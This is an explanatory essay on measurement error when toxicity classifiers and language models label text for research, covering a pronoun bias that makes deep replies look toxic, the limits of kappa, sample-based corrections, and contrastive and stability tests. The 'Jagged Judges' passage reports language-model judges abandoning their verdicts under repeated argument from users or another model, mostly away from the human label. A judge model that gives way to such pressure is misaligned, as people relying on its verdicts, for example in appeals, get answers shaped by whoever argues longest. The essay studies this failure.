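A classifier can also be checked against human labels instead of another classifier. Researchers usually report overall agreement as accuracy, F1 or kappa, and treat a high figure as sufficient reason to use the classifier's scores. These figures summarize errors across the whole dataset but don't show how the errors are distributed. If errors are more common in one part of the data than in another, a comparison between the two parts can be wrong even when the classifier is right about nearly every comment.

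### A false finding at 92% accuracy

In *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) compared Perspective's verdicts with human labels on 448,000 comments from news sites. Perspective agreed with the labels on 92% of the comments, with an F1 of 0.79. They then tested how a comment's toxicity was related to the number of likes it received and to whether it disclosed someone's race or ethnicity. Comments with more likes were slightly less toxic according to Perspective, but there was no detectable relationship between likes and toxicity when they used the human labels.

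The cause was a small imbalance in the errors. Perspective was more likely to misclassify a comment as toxic if the comment disclosed a racial or ethnic identity, though the correlation was only 0.12. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) calls such errors systematic, as opposed to random errors, which push the labels in no particular direction. In a simple comparison of two groups, random errors tend to make a real difference look smaller, while systematic errors can create a false difference or reverse a real one.

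Language models have the same problem. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models' labels led to a different conclusion than human labels did for about 31% of the hypotheses, most often by missing a real effect. More accurate models led to fewer differing conclusions, but the risk of one was no lower for tasks on which people agreed with one another.

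### How "you" made deep replies look toxic

Many studies have used toxicity scores to ask whether discussions get worse as they go on. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, tested whether language models would give the same answer as people, using 1.25 million comments in 270,967 threads from news sites. Most comments had four raters, and a comment counted as toxic if at least half of its raters said it was. By this rule, 7.6% of comments were toxic. They also measured each comment's reply depth, which is 0 for the comment that opens a thread, 1 for a reply to it, and so on.

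The share of comments labeled toxic fell by 0.12 percentage points with each level of depth when human raters did the labeling, but rose by 0.93 points when Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 answered the same question.

Most of the gap came from the word "you" and related words such as "your" and "yourself". The table shows how often each labeller flagged comments that the raters had judged non-toxic.

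| Labeller | No "you" | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5% | 51.5% |
| Detoxify | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| A single rater | 5.9% | 10.0% |

People say "you" more often when they are answering someone. Among the non-toxic comments, 23% of those that opened a thread contained a word like "you", compared with 61% of those at least six replies down.

To see how this produces a trend, suppose a labeller wrongly flags 12% of non-toxic comments without "you" and 30% of those with it, whatever their depth. (Haiku's real gap was about 17 points.) The shares of non-toxic comments it flags are:

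opening comments: 0.77 × 12% + 0.23 × 30% = 16%

deep replies: 0.39 × 12% + 0.61 × 30% = 23%

Toxicity seems to rise by seven points, although none of these comments is toxic and the labeller treats "you" the same way at every depth. When Yue and Vance compared only comments with the same number of second-person words, Haiku's trend no longer differed from the human one.

#### Rewriting the pronouns

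Comments that say "you" may also contain more questions or disagreements, and Haiku could have been reacting to those. In a 5% sample of the articles, the researchers therefore changed "you" to "they" or "them" in all 24,116 comments that contained it. This cut the false rise, the amount by which Haiku's trend exceeded the raters', by two-thirds, from 1.23 to 0.40 points per level. The opposite edit, from "they" to "you", raised Haiku's flagging rate on harmless deep replies from 9.8% to 14.6%. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article", but not the same sentence with "they".

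#### Showing the parent comment

Showing Haiku the parent comment increased its false rise among replies from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level, even though the parent comment makes clear that "you" is just the person being answered. With the parent comment included, changing the pronouns in both comments removed only a quarter of the false rise among replies where either comment addressed someone, so something else in these exchanges also contributed to it. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic made the false rise larger, and so did letting it reason at length before answering.

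All seven language models in the study had the bias to some degree. Even when each model flagged only as many comments as the raters had, it flagged non-toxic comments with four or more second-person words at least three times as often as those with none. The effect on the trend varied more between models. It was 0.49 points per level for Sonnet and between 0.18 and 0.26 for four of the five open models, while the fifth, Google's Gemma, showed no clear distortion. Haiku also over-flagged "you" on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia, but not in conversations between people and chatbots. The study tested no commercial models except Anthropic's, so the size of the bias in other companies' commercial models is unknown.

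### Could the raters be wrong instead?

The raters who assigned these labels did not see the parent comments. If deep replies are hostile in ways that readers can recognize only from the conversation, Haiku's rising trend might be the correct one.

The evidence is against this. Xenos and colleagues had already collected labels for 9,903 of these replies from raters who did see the parent comment. Toxicity in those labels again fell slightly with depth, by 0.13 points per level, while in Haiku's ratings, also made with the parent comment shown, it rose by 1.92 points per level. Haiku's bias was also just as strong on comments in which no rater had objected to anything. It flagged 8.3% of those with no second-person words and 42.9% of those with four or more.

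It is less clear whether individual verdicts are wrong. No rater called "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" toxic, but Haiku flagged it, and many readers would agree with the flag. Haiku stopped flagging the comment when "you" was changed to "they". That may be reasonable, since a direct insult is more likely to drive someone away than a remark about someone else. Yue and Vance did not ask people to judge the rewritten comments, so their evidence that the trend is false is stronger than their evidence that every extra flag is a mistake.

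Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, object more generally to treating a model's disagreement with a human label as the model's error. The three researchers and 13 language models applied the same instructions to 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. Recent models agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other, and the models disagreed mostly about texts that the researchers had also disagreed about. Clarifying a vague set of instructions increased agreement among researchers and models alike.

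This is a good reason not to assume that the human label is right. But ambiguity can't easily explain why Haiku flagged comments that no rater objected to. Two labellers can also make the same number of errors in different parts of the data, and a study that compares those parts will then get different results depending on which labeller it uses.

### What a kappa of 0.9 leaves open

Suppose a site has 500 opening comments and 500 deep replies, and people judge 50 of each to be toxic. A classifier makes 18 errors, missing nine toxic comments and wrongly flagging nine non-toxic ones. Its labels match people's on 98.2% of comments, and its kappa is 0.9. Yet its labels could show toxicity rising, falling or staying level from opening comments to deep replies, depending on how the errors are divided between the two groups.

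| | Toxic by human labels | Flagged if the misses are in openings and the false alarms in replies | Flagged if the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening comments | 50 | 41 | 59 |
| Deep replies | 50 | 59 | 41 |

Toxicity seems to rise by nearly half in one case and fall by nearly a third in the other, even though the kappa is identical. Yue and Vance likewise proved that, for their news comments, a labeller with a kappa of 0.9 that flagged as many comments as the raters did could produce any trend from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65.

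This range shows what is mathematically possible, but real labellers usually did much better. In six of the seven datasets, labellers with a higher kappa tended to distort the depth trend less, and none with a kappa of at least 0.6 reversed a trend. Haiku's kappa was only about 0.25, below the 0.43 of a single rater, so an ordinary check would have raised doubts about it. Kappa was less useful for choosing between language models. Of all seven, Sonnet, when asked to rate comments from 0 to 100, agreed best with the raters but distorted the depth trend most.

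Reporting error rates does not solve the problem either. Yue and Vance show that a labeller's trend can be split as follows:

labeller's trend = (recall − false positive rate) × human trend + structured error

The structured error is the part caused by errors being more common at some depths than at others. If it is zero, a standard correction recovers the human trend by dividing the labeller's trend by the term in brackets. Haiku caught about 65% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged about 19% of the rest, so the term in brackets is 0.65 − 0.19 = 0.46. Dividing 0.93 by 0.46 gives a rise of about 2 points per level, more than twice the false trend the correction was meant to fix.

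### Correcting estimates with a sample of human labels

A better remedy uses people to correct the result instead of approving the labeller. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) describes one version, called design-based supervised learning. A model labels every text, and experts label a sample whose selection probabilities the researcher controls. In the simplest case, where the sample is random:

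corrected share = model's share over all texts + average of (human label − model's label) in the sample

For example, a model flags 21% of opening comments and 27% of deep replies. Researchers draw 500 of each at random and find that the human labels average 13 points lower than the model's for the opening comments and 20 points lower for the replies, so the corrected shares are 8% and 7%. If some comments are more likely to be chosen than others, the researchers divide each difference by its comment's chance of selection, so that a comment with a 1% chance stands for 100. The estimate is right on average however bad the model is, because the researchers measure the model's errors directly in the sample, though a better model makes the estimate more precise.

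Yue and Vance's method, Threadsafe, assigns more of the human labels to comments that affect the trend most and are hardest to predict. In simulations on their news comments, 1,000 labels were typically enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend. Even 8,000 were not enough to distinguish the slight fall in the raters' labels from no trend.

Baumann and colleagues found that corrections reduced false discoveries to the expected level but could also raise the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels and no model labels gave false discoveries in about 10% of cases, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without correction. For a small study, the simplest protection against false discoveries may be to use only human labels.

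The human labels in the sample can be unreliable too. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, propose a two-step correction. Ordinary raters label the whole sample, and an expert judges a subset, again selected with known probabilities. The expert's verdicts are used to correct the raters' labels, and the corrected labels are then used to correct the model's. In tests that included Wikipedia comments, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's verdicts alone, when the raters' labels were informative.

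None of these methods can correct a mistake that the raters or experts share, because they estimate how a particular group of people, following a particular procedure, would have labeled every text. The procedure can change the results considerably. In the news comments, replies to toxic comments were 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as replies to other comments when labels came from all of a comment's raters, but 1.63 times as likely when each comment's label came from one rater.

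### Contrastive tests

The pronoun experiment is a contrastive test, which changes one feature of a text or its setting and checks whether the verdict changes as it should. Such tests can find a bias that overall agreement hides, and they need far fewer examples.

Berezin and colleagues propose several kinds of test. One keeps the words and changes the context, as with the two uses of "Keep the hell out". Another changes the wording but keeps the harm, for example by replacing an open threat with a coded one. A third removes context to check whether the system indicates uncertainty or passes the case to a person. A fourth changes only the platform's rules, which should leave the estimate of harm unchanged.

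*Calling the Bluff* (2026) reports a small test using 60 pairs of dialogues in Chinese and English. The dialogues in each pair ended with the same message and differed only in context. In one, the speaker was reporting or opposing something harmful, and in the other they were endorsing it or recruiting for it. The models judged both dialogues correctly in at most two pairs. Tossing a coin for each dialogue would have got about 15 pairs right, so the models were probably giving both dialogues the same verdict nearly every time. The researchers wrote the labels themselves without independent review, and they present the test as exploratory.

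Writing such pairs by hand is slow. *ModelCitizens* (2025) used GPT-4o to invent a harmful and a harmless conversation around each of 2,520 existing posts about minority groups. People rated the invented context as high quality for 86% of the posts. Invented conversations are probably tidier than real ones, though, so a model that classifies them correctly may still misclassify a real thread.

A contrastive test also presupposes a definition of toxicity, because someone has to decide how the score should change. If someone translates the insult for the recipient who couldn't read it, Berezin and colleagues would expect its score to rise, but a moderator enforcing a ban on insults would expect no change.

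### Stability tests

When a language model acts as a judge, its verdict may depend on details unrelated to the text. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models on 14 tasks, including judging toxic statements about minority groups. The researchers repeated each question, added a string of random characters to the instructions, or swapped the order of two arguments. On average, these variations changed between 2% and 9% of a model's verdicts.

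Arguing with the models had a much larger effect. Over ten turns, repeated mild doubt changed 19% of yes-or-no toxicity verdicts, a false claim that other reviewers disagreed changed 25%, and a second language model that adapted its arguments changed 69%. Across all tasks with human labels, most changes were away from the human label.

The researchers chose borderline texts, which inflates the rates for the milder challenges, and they did not test how often people would change their verdicts when challenged. Most moderation systems also use a single verdict from the model without challenging it. The results matter more for automated appeals, where a user could keep arguing until the model changed its verdict.

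A judge can pass a stability test and still be wrong. When Yue and Vance had Haiku label the 5% sample again, only 2.4% of its verdicts changed and the false trend barely moved. Comparing several models has a similar weakness, because models that share a bias will agree on the same mistakes. All seven models in the news study over-flagged "you". Where models do disagree, Nakamura and colleagues suggest that people review the texts, and *Jagged Judges* found that disagreement was the best simple predictor of which verdicts would change under pressure.

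### Ten requirements for a successor to Perspective

Hartmann and colleagues set out ten requirements for whatever replaces Perspective. The last column gives the main difficulty with each.

| Requirement | What it asks for | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A fixed, citable version behind every score | Language changes, so old versions must stay available beside new ones |
| Validity | A stated construct, and the conditions in which the tool measures it | Users can ignore the limits |
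| Contextuality | Room for the speaker, the target and earlier messages | Collects personal data |
| Uncertainty | A score that reflects how far people agree | Needs many raters per text |
| Multilinguality | Separate tests and results for each language | Needs raters in every language |
| Independence | An open-source tool, separate from vendors and from the systems it evaluates | Somebody still has to maintain it |
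| Transparency | Open weights, training data and labelling instructions | Can expose raters and writers |
| Legitimacy | A definition made with affected communities that keeps their disagreements | Someone chooses who represents them |
| Accountability | Continuous independent audits, with published fixes | Auditors need access and money |
| Sustainability | Funding from several institutions | Grants end sooner than the need for maintenance |

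Hartmann and colleagues propose this list but have not built a tool that meets it or estimated what one would cost. They judge that no available classifier meets both the reproducibility and the validity requirements. Parts of the proposed governance already exist elsewhere. For example, EleutherAI gives each test in its evaluation software a version number that goes up when the test changes. In 2022 Meta handed its Dynabench project to the non-profit MLCommons instead of closing it, and Hartmann and colleagues wish Jigsaw had done the same. They propose that three academic associations set up a permanent working group with its own funding.

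The requirements would fix many of Perspective's faults, including scores that changed without notice, but they don't directly address structured error. A tool could be open, well documented and accurate in every language, and still give scores that rise with reply depth when toxicity doesn't. The validity requirement could cover this if developers had to state which comparisons a tool supports and publish its false positive rates for the groups being compared, such as opening comments and deep replies.

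A tool must also use context well, not just accept it. Haiku's false trend grew when it was given the parent comment, so a successor would have to pass contrastive tests of how it uses such information.

The need for context also conflicts with privacy, especially for reclaimed slurs, which a tool can rarely judge without personal details about the speaker. Publishing details about raters so that others can trace a bias to its source creates a similar risk. Hartmann and colleagues note that the people whose data a tool would hold are often those whom exposure could hurt most. They released their archive of Perspective's scores with record identifiers but without the texts.

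Part of the conflict is avoidable, because a site can run a tool with open weights on its own computers, so the earlier comments in a thread never leave the site. Those comments would be enough context to judge "Keep the hell out". For facts about the speaker, Berezin and colleagues advise against inferring protected traits unless it is necessary and justified, and Hartmann and colleagues want a tool to report missing context instead of scoring as though it were irrelevant. A tool that followed this advice would often return "not enough information" for a slur between two strangers' accounts, and a moderator with no more information would still have to decide whether to remove it.
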